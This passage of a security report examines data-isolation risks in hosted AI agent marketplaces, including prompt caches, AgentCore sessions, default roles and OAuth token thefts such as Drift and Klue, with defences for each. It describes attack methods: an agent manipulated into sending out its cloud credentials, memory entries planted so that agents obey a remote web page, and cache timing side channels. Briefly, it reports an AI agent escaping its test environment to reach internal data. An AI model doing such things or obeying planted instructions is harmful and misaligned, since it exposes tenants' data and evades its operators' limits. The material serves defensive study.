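A server can give each tenant its own cache, or keep one cache and assign each tenant a salt, a secret value that the server mixes into the label of each cached block. The same text then gets a different label for each tenant, so blocks never match across tenants. With either method, tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached blocks.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to have little downside, because different users rarely send prompts with long matching beginnings. That may be true of chatbot conversations, but requests from buyers of the same agent all begin with the same instructions. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Sun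 and colleagues estimated the effect on price by placing public agent instructions in front of 5,713 recorded chat requests. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache.

The cost depends heavily on how often each buyer uses the agent. In the hypothetical service, a buyer with 1,000 invoices a month sends about one every ten minutes during working hours. OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes and renews it with each use, so this buyer's copy of the instructions would stay in the cache all day. A buyer with 20 invoices a month would usually find the cache empty. OpenAI would then charge the seller 1.25 times the normal price to write the instructions to the cache, instead of the 0.1 times it charges to read them on most current models.

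Selective sharing avoids most of this cost. In the design that Sun and colleagues prefer, all customers share the cache for the fixed instructions, and each customer's cache becomes separate before the first private token. This raised the estimated price by only 1.7% to 2.5% and left no private text available to other customers. The shared part must end where a cache block ends, because a block containing both instructions and private text would expose the private text.

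Existing controls do not quite provide this. OpenAI's key separates the instructions too. So does vLLM's salt, because it enters the label of the first block and affects every label after it. But OpenAI's newer models let a seller mark where caching should stop. The hypothetical seller could put that mark after the shared instructions, so that invoices never enter the cache. OpenAI presents this as a way to save money, but it should also prevent this leak. However, if an agent calls the model five times about one invoice, the seller would pay full price each time the model reads it.

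A seller without any of these controls could insert a secret code for each buyer into the prompt, just before the private text. Sun and colleagues found that this added 17 to 24 tokens but could interfere with the model's answers. In tests with local models, correct answers fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, depending on the code's form. A small trial with a commercial model showed no loss.

Other designs try to recognise sensitive text automatically. *CachePrune* (2026) describes a system that shares only the parts of a prompt it identifies as harmless. Such a filter may recognise a telephone number, but a price for oak boards doesn't look private without knowing who is negotiating it. For an agent, sharing only the text its seller wrote is safer.

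### How practical is the attack?

Reading a long business prompt word by word is probably impractical on today's commercial services. Sun and colleagues seem to have got furthest on a live service, recovering eight words, each from a list of four, through a commercial relay. The attack itself took 128 requests. They estimate that choosing each word from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests, including the checks needed to confirm the result. Two attempts with lists of eight failed because one response in each did not reuse the text the researchers already knew.

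Business documents also tend to contain several unknowns close together. Suppose the competitor knows the layout of the mill's invoices and has narrowed the furniture maker's invoice to 100 possible numbers, 30 dates and 5,000 totals. Testing each item separately would take at most 5,130 guesses, but if all three fall within one cache block, the competitor has to guess them together, from 15 million combinations. OpenAI reports cache matches for its older models in steps of 128 tokens. Its newer models normally match only up to the end of a message, which seems to rule out guessing a message piece by piece.

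Checking for a known document is much more realistic. Sun and Xiao built a system that answered questions using 48 Wikipedia articles. Their attacker knew when the victim asked a question and tried to identify which of four passages the system retrieved. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. If buyers of the hypothetical agent all consult the same tax guide, they could similarly reveal which rule they are looking up.

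These results come from servers that the researchers controlled. When requests were sent to four servers in turn, the advantage of a single guess fell to 0.11 or less. False alarms also matter when an attacker checks many documents. Sun and Xiao estimate that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is.

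No public report seems to describe a real theft of customer data by this method, and researchers who tested it on commercial services targeted their own accounts. But an attack would be hard to notice because, in the hypothetical seller's logs, the competitor would appear to be submitting ordinary documents to an agent it had paid for.

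## Shared machines, broad permissions and build systems

The hypothetical invoice agent opens files from strangers, unpacks attachments and may write short programs to add up long tables. If an attacker takes over the agent's code, the damage depends on what else runs on the same machine and on what the agent's cloud credentials permit.

### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

The operating system gives each process, or running program, its own memory, but processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. If the hypothetical seller ran one process for the furniture maker and another for its competitor on the same server, an attacker who controlled the competitor's process could probably read the furniture maker's invoices from the disk.

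A container gives a program its own view of the disk, the network and other processes. Containers start quickly and cost little, so many sellers package their agents this way. But all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for files or memory. A flaw in the kernel, or a container with overly permissive settings, can let an attacker escape one container and get into the others.

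A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine what looks like separate hardware. An attacker generally needs a flaw in the hypervisor to escape, and a hypervisor has far less exposed code than a kernel. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start, so cloud platforms also use stripped-down ones called microVMs. Cornelißen reports in *AgentCorruption* (2026) that AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses microVMs built with AWS's Firecracker software.

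AgentCore can also run agents on ordinary rented servers in the seller's account. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, several agents can share one of these servers and its files, and neither processes nor containers form a security boundary between them. "All agents that share an instance must be mutually trusted," AWS writes, which rules out sharing between competitors. AWS assigns one server to each session (a connected series of requests), and the seller has to put buyers who don't trust each other in different sessions.

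### What a session's machine keeps apart

In AgentCore's standard version, the seller's program sends a session ID with each request, and AgentCore starts a microVM for each new ID. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each microVM has its own computing resources, memory and files. Later requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, so the agent can continue where it left off. By default, AgentCore shuts down the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and wipes its memory.

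This prevents a common kind of accident. Suppose the agent crashes while processing one of the competitor's invoices and leaves a temporary copy on the disk. The furniture maker's session runs on another machine, so it cannot open the copy, which disappears when the competitor's machine shuts down. But a seller can attach permanent storage to a session, and files there survive the shutdown.

There is much less separation inside the machine. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, file permissions have no effect in permanent storage because the agent is the only user and every access check succeeds. If the hypothetical seller processed several buyers' invoices in one session to save start-up time, the microVM would not separate those buyers' data.

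AgentCore also does not check that a session belongs to the caller. It checks only that the session ID has the right format and that the caller may use the agent. If the seller's website accepts whatever session ID the user's browser sends, someone at the competitor could substitute the furniture maker's session ID and continue that session, with its conversation and files.

Session IDs must have at least 33 characters, which makes random ones practically impossible to guess. But AWS's sample code builds an ID from the word "user", a six-digit number, the word "conversation" and an eight-digit number. A random identifier appears only in a comment. A developer who copied the pattern and numbered customers in order would make the IDs much easier to guess. An ID also stays valid until the seller deletes the agent, even though the machine behind it changes.

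AWS tells sellers to use the user's verified login to look up the session ID on their own server. For sensitive services, AWS recommends that each user or tenant call the agent under a separate cloud identity, which it calls the strongest control. Because AgentCore checks permission for the agent and not for the session, separate identities seem to fully prevent one buyer from reaching another's session only if each buyer also has its own copy of the agent.

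Separate identities make misuse easier to detect. AWS's activity log records the caller and the session ID together, so the seller can set an alarm for a session that one identity opened and another used. If a single server calls the agent for all 400 buyers, the alarm never goes off because every entry shows the same identity.

A microVM also does not limit what the agent's credentials can do elsewhere. Each agent has an execution role, and a metadata service inside the machine supplies temporary credentials for that role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* cautions that any code or person with access to the machine can obtain them. AWS explains on its security blog that the role applies to everything the agent does, and that the seller cannot narrow it for a single request in AgentCore's settings. In a pooled version of the hypothetical service, the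 furniture maker and its competitor would therefore have separate machines, but both would hold credentials for the same database.

AWS takes responsibility for keeping the microVMs apart and updating their kernels. It makes the seller responsible for the role's permissions, matching users to sessions and defending against prompt injection.

### Default roles that reached every agent

In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of the roles that AWS's starter toolkit created. The toolkit is a command-line program for deploying agents on AgentCore. One command sets up the agent, a memory store, a repository for the agent's packaged code and an execution role.

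Unit 42 found that the role's permissions contained wildcards, which stand for every resource of a given type, where they could have named one agent's own resources. A role that the toolkit created for one agent could therefore do the following throughout the account:

- read and change the memories of every other agent
- download the packaged code of any agent, and of unrelated programs in the same registry
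- start any other agent, including agents with more authority
- run code in any code interpreter, a separate sandbox where agents execute programs they have written

The last permission could give an attacker more access than the agent's own role allowed. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent with few permissions could run code in an interpreter with many.

A caller with permission to read an agent's memories still needs the memory store's identifier, which ends in a string of random-looking characters. Unit 42 found the identifier in a settings file inside the target agent's packaged code, which the default role could also download. Permission to download code may look harmless to someone reviewing a role, but here it exposed the identifier needed to read the memories.

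Unit 42 called the flaw "Agent God Mode". Its scenario assumes the attacker already controls an agent, so it shows how much damage would follow but not how easily an attacker could gain that control.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS gave its explanation on 28 January 2026. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. Its security team told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is sound, but the toolkit appeals to developers because it saves them from writing permissions by hand, and those who want to avoid that work may not read the warning.

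### AgentCorruption

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how an outsider could take the first step. It published its findings on 8 October 2026, alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026).

According to Cornelißen, the researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for sending web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to the researchers' server, and it did. An agent with a command-line tool did the same. The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer, so they no longer needed the agent.

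The default execution role determined what they could do next. It covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region (one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its cloud). The table shows what Zenity did with each permission, and what an attacker could do with it if the hypothetical seller ran 400 agents, one per buyer, in one account with that role.

| The role could | Zenity used this to | In the hypothetical service |
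|---|---|---|
| List logs | Find every agent and memory store in the region | Locate all 400 buyers' agents |
| Download packaged code | Obtain other agents' source code | Copy the seller's prompts and any keys left in the packages |
| Start other agents | Call internal agents that outsiders should not reach | Give tasks to the furniture maker's agent |
| Read stored sessions | Read all users' private conversations | Read the furniture maker's questions about its suppliers |
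| Create and delete stored events | Alter conversation histories and long-term memories | Change what the agent remembers about a supplier |
| Fetch stored secrets | Obtain keys for connected services | Collect keys to buyers' accounting systems |

Stolen credentials expire after some hours, so Zenity also planted notes in other agents' long-term memory to keep control. Each note told the agent to consult a web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. The notes stay in memory after the credentials expire, and the page's owner can change the instructions at any time. After such an attack, the hypothetical seller would have to inspect the memories of all 400 agents as well as replace the credentials.

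AWS received Zenity's report about the metadata service on 25 December 2025 and a second one about the default role on 12 January 2026. It made two changes:

- On 14 February, it moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service. A program now has to request a token first and present it to get the credentials, which defeats tools that can only fetch a web address. Code that can send both requests still succeeds.
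- Between 22 June and 29 September, it narrowed the default role. Zenity found at the end of that period that the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch keys from AWS's secret store. AWS had tightened other permissions too.

AWS does not consider any of this a vulnerability. It closed the first report as "informative", and a spokesperson told the news sites CSO Online and The Next Web that the research described "expected and documented behavior". AWS's documentation says that code in the machine can obtain the role's credentials, and that the default roles are unsuitable for live services. However, AWS added the warning about the roles only after Unit 42's report, and it later removed the most dangerous permissions, apparently because it had concluded that a warning was not enough.

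A new default normally affects only roles created afterwards, so a seller that deployed its agents before autumn 2026 should inspect its existing roles.

Attackers may also be able to obtain the credentials without manipulating a model. In late September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* on flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes. A role with narrow permissions limits the damage however an attacker obtains the credentials.

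### Dialogflow CX and the limits of these failures

Researchers found a similar weakness in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building conversational agents. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports that the researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a malicious agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same Google Cloud project.

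The Google attack is harder to start than Zenity's because it requires permission to edit an agent, which someone who only chats with the agent doesn't have. The attacker is more likely to be a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's login. But some sellers let buyers customise their agents. If the hypothetical seller did this by giving buyers edit permission inside one shared project, any of the 400 buyers could be the attacker.

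In all three cases, the attack stayed within one AWS account or Google project. If the furniture maker and its competitor had each run the hypothetical agent in their own AWS account, AgentCorruption could have exposed the furniture maker's other agents to an attacker, but not the competitor's.

The same failures can expose one buyer's data to another if the seller keeps several buyers in one account, which is common. In an example from AWS, a retailer and a healthcare company both call the same agent in the seller's account. AWS's policies control who may call the agent, but not whose records it opens once it is running.

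In a fully pooled service, where one role covers all 400 buyers' data, an attacker who controlled one agent would not need to reach a second to access other buyers' data. Running 400 separate agents in one account would have been little safer with the old default role.

### The Smithery case

Smithery is a registry of tool servers and hosts many of the servers it lists. A publisher submits code through GitHub, a website for sharing source code, and Smithery builds and runs it. This is much like an agent marketplace, because customers send their keys to programs that other people wrote and that all run on one company's infrastructure.

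On 10 June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found a serious flaw in Smithery's build system, which turns publishers' source code into packages that a machine can run. Each publisher supplied a settings file that specified which folder to build from, but the system did not check that this folder was part of the publisher's own code.

GitGuardian's researchers submitted a server to Smithery whose settings named a folder outside their code. The build then included the home folder of the account that ran Smithery's builds, and the researchers' build instructions sent them its contents. One file held a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used.

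The build system needed the token to store finished packages with Fly.io. But Fly.io used one type of token both for storing packages and for controlling machines, and Smithery's token had permission for both. The researchers could use it to list 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted tool servers and some of which were parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers could also run commands with full administrator rights on the machines behind these applications.

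To demonstrate the risk to customers, the researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one hosted server and found a client's API key in it. An attacker could have done the same across the platform, collecting thousands of customers' keys for hundreds of outside services. Most of the tool servers used fixed, long-lived keys, so stolen keys could have remained usable for a long time. An attacker could also have altered the servers' replies to inject instructions into the agents that called them.

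Better isolation between the running servers would not have helped. Fly.io already separated them with hardware virtualisation, the technique behind virtual machines, and GitGuardian did not need to break it. The token gave control of every machine from outside. Several weaknesses in the way Smithery built and managed the servers made this possible:

1. The build system accepted a folder outside the publisher's code.
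2. A powerful token was in a folder that a publisher's build could read.
3. The token could control machines, although the build system needed it only to store packages.
4. One Fly.io organisation contained all the applications, so one token could cover them all.

A check on the folder would have stopped this attack at the start. A token that could only store packages would not have let the researchers run commands on customers' servers, though it might have let them tamper with packages. Splitting the servers among several organisations, each with its own token, would have reduced the number the researchers could reach.

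GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June, and Smithery acknowledged it the same day. Smithery replaced the token and partially fixed the flaw on 14 June, then completed the fix on 15 June. AWS took much longer to change its default role, but it had to consider customers whose agents might depend on the old permissions, while Smithery only had to correct its own system.

GitGuardian published its account on 15 October and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GitGuardian did not explain who looked for evidence or what records they had. An attacker who only listened to traffic might have left few traces, so the lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive.

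AWS's starter toolkit also had a flaw in its build process. Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks* describes how an attacker could bypass a check on who owned a storage location and insert code into an agent during the build. AWS fixed this in version 0.1.13. The flaw was rated 5.8 out of 10 for severity, but an attacker whose code is in an agent from the start can misuse even a carefully written role.

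### Narrowing roles and credentials

The most useful control is a separate execution role for each agent, which grants access only to that agent's memory, files and logs. If the hypothetical seller ran a dedicated agent for each buyer, it could create the 400 roles from one template. An attacker who stole the furniture maker's credentials could then reach only the furniture maker's resources, even if all the agents shared an account.

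An error in the template would affect all 400 roles, so the seller should check it before use. AWS offers IAM Access Analyzer for checking permissions. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reported that AWS was also using a system called Greenlight to examine agents' access controls. Automated reasoning determines what the rules allow from the rules themselves, so it can find a wildcard that nobody thought to test.

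A pooled agent has one role for all its buyers, so it needs temporary credentials for each buyer. AWS suggests that the agent request these while it runs. The seller has to be careful about who can make that request, because if the agent's role permits requests for any buyer's credentials, a thief who steals the role can request those of all 400 buyers, one after another.

The seller can avoid this by requiring the user's signed login token for the exchange and giving the agent's own role no access to buyers' data. An attacker who took over the furniture maker's session could then use its token, but would have no token for the competitor.

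Another option is to keep buyers' credentials out of the agent's machine and check every tool call in a gateway, as the shared design in the Axonius post from HKU SPACE AI Hub does. This protects buyers only if the agent has no other route to the data, so its execution role must not be able to open the database directly.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Smithery's build system could have used a token that expired after a few minutes and allowed it to store only one package. But the credentials Zenity stole from AgentCore were already temporary, and a few hours were enough to copy conversations and plant notes in memory.

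### Blocking metadata access and outbound traffic

The seller has to leave the metadata service on because the agent's legitimate code needs it, but can stop the model's tools from calling it. A tool for fetching web pages should refuse any address that belongs to the machine itself or its internal network, including when an outside page redirects there. AWS gives similar advice about a management program inside each microVM, which can provide command-line access to that session. An agent that can run arbitrary code can make the request without the tool, so the remaining protection is a role with narrow permissions.

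An outbound allowlist limits an agent to contacting approved destinations. The hypothetical agent needs to reach its buyers' accounting systems, the model provider and a few AWS services. A firewall that blocked everything else would have stopped Zenity's agent from sending credentials to the researchers' server. An agent could still include credentials in its reply, so an attacker who can chat with it may get them that way.

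The list also has to cover less obvious channels. In an earlier study, Unit 42 got around the restrictions on AgentCore's code interpreter through the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, and an attacker who runs the server that answers those lookups can collect it. Attackers can also rent space on AWS's storage service and could send stolen data there, so AWS recommends allowing only the storage location the agent needs.

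A seller may be able to detect the use of leaked credentials. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes a rule that raises an alert when an agent's role calls an AWS service for the first time. The rule should detect a role that suddenly starts fetching secrets, but it would probably miss an attacker reading other agents' memories, because those requests go to AgentCore, which every agent already uses. It matches roles by name, so a seller that replaces the default roles should keep the naming pattern or adjust the rule.

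### Isolated builds and separate accounts

A build runs code that the seller may not have written, so it should happen in a temporary virtual machine that contains no credentials. A separate program can then collect the finished package and store it. With this arrangement, GitGuardian's researchers could still have read the builder's home folder but would have found no token there. Packages should not contain secrets either.

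Separate accounts protect against mistakes in all the other controls, because a wildcard in a role's permissions cannot cross the account boundary by itself. The hypothetical seller could create an account for each of its 400 buyers, with software to manage them, or put 20 buyers in each of 20 accounts. In the second case, an attacker who took over one account would reach 20 buyers instead of 400.

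The seller's control plane still has to update the agents in all these accounts. If it uses one credential for all of them, anyone who steals that credential could reach all 400 buyers, much as Smithery's token gave access to 3,243 applications. The seller can reduce this risk by using a different credential for each account and keeping these credentials away from the machines that build the code.

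## One seller's stored credentials open many buyers' systems

A seller can give each buyer a separate cloud account and still store the credentials for all the buyers' systems in one place. The hypothetical invoice agent needs credentials to search each buyer's mail for invoices, check contracts in the buyer's files, and schedule payments in the buyer's ledger. An intruder who copies these credentials can access the buyers' systems without going through the agent.

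### Why the seller holds tokens, and what a thief can do with them

The agent works at night and at weekends, when nobody at the furniture maker is there to sign in. Once the finance manager has approved the connection and its list of permissions, called scopes, OAuth keeps it working in three steps:

1. The accounting system gives the seller's server two tokens. The access token opens the ledger for a short time, often about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, sometimes until somebody cancels it.
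2. The agent attaches the access token to each request.
3. When the access token expires, the server presents the refresh token, usually with a secret that identifies the seller's application, and receives a new access token.

The manager's password and second login factor therefore protect only the original approval.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief who copies one appears in the accounting system's logs under the name of the application that the furniture maker approved. Microsoft (2026) examined a year of thefts from companies that keep customer records in Salesforce and found that the thieves' activity often looked just like an integration's normal work, without the odd sign-ins that security software usually looks for. Anyone who checks may still notice something unusual in the thief's network address, the name of the program making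 the requests or the amount of data it reads.

### The Drift theft

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Salesforce listed it on its AppExchange marketplace, which has since become part of AgentExchange. Like the hypothetical invoice agent, Drift is an AI agent listed on a marketplace, although no account of the theft suggests that anyone manipulated its model.

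According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. There they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They used personal access tokens, which replace an engineer's password on GitHub, and took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and copied the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

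CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or moved from there to AWS. The stolen secrets would be an obvious way to reach AWS, but Salesloft has not confirmed that the attacker used them.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes queries that counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved the records. The attacker searched the results for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain credentials because people sometimes paste them in when asking for help. The theft could therefore lead to break-ins at systems never connected to Drift.

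Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) later made the stronger claim that more than 700 had been compromised.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed the product from its marketplace. At first, Salesloft said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic (2025), a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one of its mailboxes had been exposed. Customers who relied on Salesloft's first statement could have left their mail connections open for eight more days.

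### The Klue breach

Klue sells market intelligence. Its Battlecards product gives sales staff notes on competitors and exchanges data with the staff's customer records. Battlecards was an ordinary integration rather than an AI agent, and it is unclear whether customers got it through a marketplace. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Salesforce described it only as an application that individual customers had installed.

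The breach began with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and left active after abandoning the prototype, according to Huntress (2026), a security firm that was a Klue customer and a victim of the breach. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) identifies a GitHub personal access token, apparently the same credential. CrowdStrike, the security company Klue hired to investigate, could not establish how the attacker had obtained the token.

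On 11 June 2026, the attacker used the token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected access and refresh tokens, and the attacker's scripts then queried customers' Salesforce systems. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) describes scripts that requested as much of each table as possible, in batches of up to 2,000 records.

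Salesforce warned Klue about suspicious activity on 12 June. Klue says it shut down the affected programs and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning, while Datadog dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. Klue also disabled its connections to nine services, including Google Drive, Slack and Zoom. On 17 June, Salesforce announced that it had disabled the Battlecards integration on its side. By then, five days had passed since the last sign of the attacker in Klue's systems, so the step was mainly a precaution.

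*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) names Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium as affected security firms. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations are confirmed victims, including the password manager LastPass. There may be many more. Someone claiming to have the stolen data threatened to publicly name nearly 200 companies, but Huntress could not verify the claim.

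The attacker took business contacts, price quotes and sales staff's notes from Huntress, but no passwords or payment details. A group calling itself Icarus began sending extortion emails on 16 June and posted Huntress's data online six days later.

Both attackers used GitHub credentials to reach customers' tokens, and neither needed a flaw in Salesforce. The Drift attacker spent months in Salesloft's systems, exported data for at least ten days and looked for more credentials. The Klue attacker seems to have finished in about a day and wanted a ransom. Drift's use of AI made no visible difference to the theft. But an agent could make such a theft worse if buyers connect it to more systems than they would an ordinary integration. The invoice agent needs tokens for mail, files and the ledger, so a thief would get access to all three at each buyer.

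### When the seller's own supplier holds the keys

A seller might leave its buyers' credentials with another company, such as Airbyte, which moves data between business applications and stores the credentials for both ends. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026), by Airbyte's chief executive, describes an intrusion on 16 November 2026. The attacker got in through a poorly secured MCP server and a tool for building connectors that could reach Airbyte's internal network. For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read stored credentials or could not rule it out. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken the data those customers were moving.

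The attacker had secrets from Airbyte's build system by 11 a.m. and first read customers' credentials at 6:20 p.m. Staff declared an emergency at 10:36 p.m. and had shut down the whole service by 4:45 a.m. Customers of Airbyte's hybrid product, which handles data on their own infrastructure, were unaffected. If the hypothetical seller had kept its buyers' ledger credentials in Airbyte's cloud version, the breach could have exposed the furniture maker, even though it had never heard of Airbyte.

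Trigger.dev, a platform where developers run AI agents and other automated jobs, had a similar breach on 1 November. Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, reported that an attacker read the environment variables of some customer organisations. Developers often keep keys in these variables, so such a breach could give an attacker the credentials a seller uses for all its buyers.

WorkOS also supplies many software companies, in its case with login services. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that a researcher's AI agent escaped its test environment, got into an internal sales tool, and retrieved contact details and summaries of conversations with customers. The incident was not a theft of stored tokens, and WorkOS found that it affected only its sales and support data. It is therefore not an example of a shared supplier exposing the buyers of its customers'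 products.

A single employee's connection to an AI tool can also expose a company's systems. Trend Micro reports that malware infected an employee's computer at Context.ai, an AI tool company, around February 2026. The attacker later entered Context.ai's AWS environment and took users' OAuth tokens, including one for the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to some of its internal systems.

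### Which defences would have stopped the thefts

The Drift and Klue attackers both had to get into the seller's engineering systems, collect tokens, use them to access customers' systems and export the records. Each defence applies to a different step.

**Narrow scopes** limit what a thief can export. Datadog found that some of the Klue attacker's queries failed because the account behind the token lacked permission to read a table. An integration often inherits the permissions of the person who approved it, so an administrator's approval can expose far more than the product needs. The furniture maker could instead create an account for the invoice agent that can read invoices and schedule payments but cannot open payroll. A website chat agent may need to create sales leads but not read old support cases. Such a limit would have kept the Drift attacker away from many of the passwords, but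 not from the records Drift needed.

**Short access token lifetimes** protect less if the thief also has the refresh token. A one-hour limit would not have ended a ten-day theft by someone who could renew the token. In the Klue breach, Datadog saw the attacker use refresh tokens in only some customers' systems, perhaps because the theft ended so quickly. Some services replace the refresh token each time an application uses it and treat a second use of the old one as a sign of theft. This can reveal the theft, but only after either the thief or the real application has tried to renew.

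Short-lived credentials would have helped more at the start of the Klue breach. If the credential for the abandoned prototype had expired after a month, it would probably have been useless to the attacker. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens on GitHub and moved to credentials that expire automatically. Salesloft has also stopped using personal access tokens.

**Binding a token to the sender's key** prevents a thief who has copied only the token from using it. In one method, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the seller's server creates a private key and uses it to sign a fresh proof for every request, which a thief without the key cannot produce. The accounting system checks each proof against a fingerprint of the key that it attached to the token. Mutual TLS works similarly, using certificates that both computers present when they connect.

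Either method could have made copied Drift tokens useless if the attacker could not reach the private key. The Klue case is harder to protect against because the attacker's code ran inside the service that used the tokens and might have copied the key too. A hardware device can prevent copying, but malicious code in the service could still use the device to sign requests until somebody removed the code.

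**Per-tenant encryption keys** protect tokens in storage. The seller encrypts each buyer's tokens with a different key, so someone who copies the database can't use the tokens without the keys. This might have stopped the Drift attacker from collecting tokens, but Salesloft has not said how it stored them. It would probably not have stopped the code in Klue's integration service, which could read each token when the service decrypted it for normal use. Separate keys also add little protection if one execution role can use all of them.

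**Network restrictions** have the best evidence, because one blocked the Drift attacker. Okta, a login software company and Drift customer, allowed Drift's token to work only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen token on the company's Salesforce system and failed because the request came from an unapproved address. Drift had published its address range before the theft, so other customers could have set the same restriction.

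Few buyers restricted access to approved IP addresses. CyberScoop describes setting up this restriction as slow manual work that needs help from every vendor involved, and Okta says that many business applications do not offer it. The restriction might not have blocked all of the Klue theft. Microsoft recorded queries from an outside address, which the restriction could have blocked. But Klue says that Salesforce's warning concerned activity from Klue's own integration service, so some requests may have come from an approved address.

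With **token exchange**, the seller's server trades a user's login token for a narrower, temporary one, which reduces the need to store powerful tokens. This suits work that a user starts. But Drift answers strangers on a website, and services such as Klue's run in the background, so they can't count on one of the customer's employees being signed in.

A seller can still use the idea for background work by keeping refresh tokens in a small, separate service that gives the agent only short-lived access tokens for the current buyer. Code planted in the agent could then steal those access tokens but not the refresh tokens. The Klue attacker would have needed to break into this second service to keep access for longer than a few minutes or hours.

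### Cutting off an integration in an emergency

Revocation came too late to prevent most of the known damage in both cases. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens two days after the last theft that Google dated, and the Klue attacker had about a day before revocation. But revocation still protects data the thief has not yet taken, because stolen tokens can keep working until someone revokes them.

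The seller can often cancel every OAuth token at once. Salesloft did this by replacing the central keys that identified Drift to other services. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, so they had to cancel those keys themselves in the other application. The marketplace operator may also be able to disconnect the product, as Salesforce did in both cases.

The buyer shouldn't wait for either. Combining the advice from Huntress, FINRA and Larsen and colleagues, the furniture maker would do the following if somebody broke into the hypothetical seller:

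1. Disable the invoice agent in the accounting system, the mail service and the file store, and revoke its tokens in each.
2. End the agent's active sessions, because removing an integration does not always close sessions that are already open.
3. Replace any API keys that the agent used.
4. Save the logs and look for unfamiliar addresses, large exports and queries that the agent does not normally make.
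5. Search the exposed mail and files for passwords and keys, and replace those too.

Step 5 is easy to forget, but it addresses what the Drift attacker was looking for. Step 1 should cover every connection, even if the seller has mentioned only one, because the initial advice about Drift was too narrow.

An emergency shutdown also disrupts customers' work. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September 2025. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, where Salesloft had found no malicious activity, so customers' records stopped updating between the two systems. Airbyte was still restoring some OAuth connections more than two weeks after its breach. If the hypothetical seller had to cancel every token, 400 companies would need another way to pay their suppliers. The seller should therefore be able to cancel one buyer's tokens, or one type of connection, without shutting down the rest.

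Okta supports IPSIE, a proposed standard that would let applications send one another alerts about a compromise and revoke tokens in a uniform way. This could save hours in an emergency, but only once someone has noticed the theft.

### How much the invoice agent could expose

Suppose each of the hypothetical seller's 400 buyers has connected three systems, receives 1,000 invoices a month and keeps three years of them in its ledger. The seller then holds 1,200 refresh tokens, which give access to 14.4 million invoices as well as the buyers' mail and files. If the ledgers return 2,000 records per request, as Salesforce does, a thief with all the tokens can copy every invoice in 7,200 requests, which takes two hours at one request a second.

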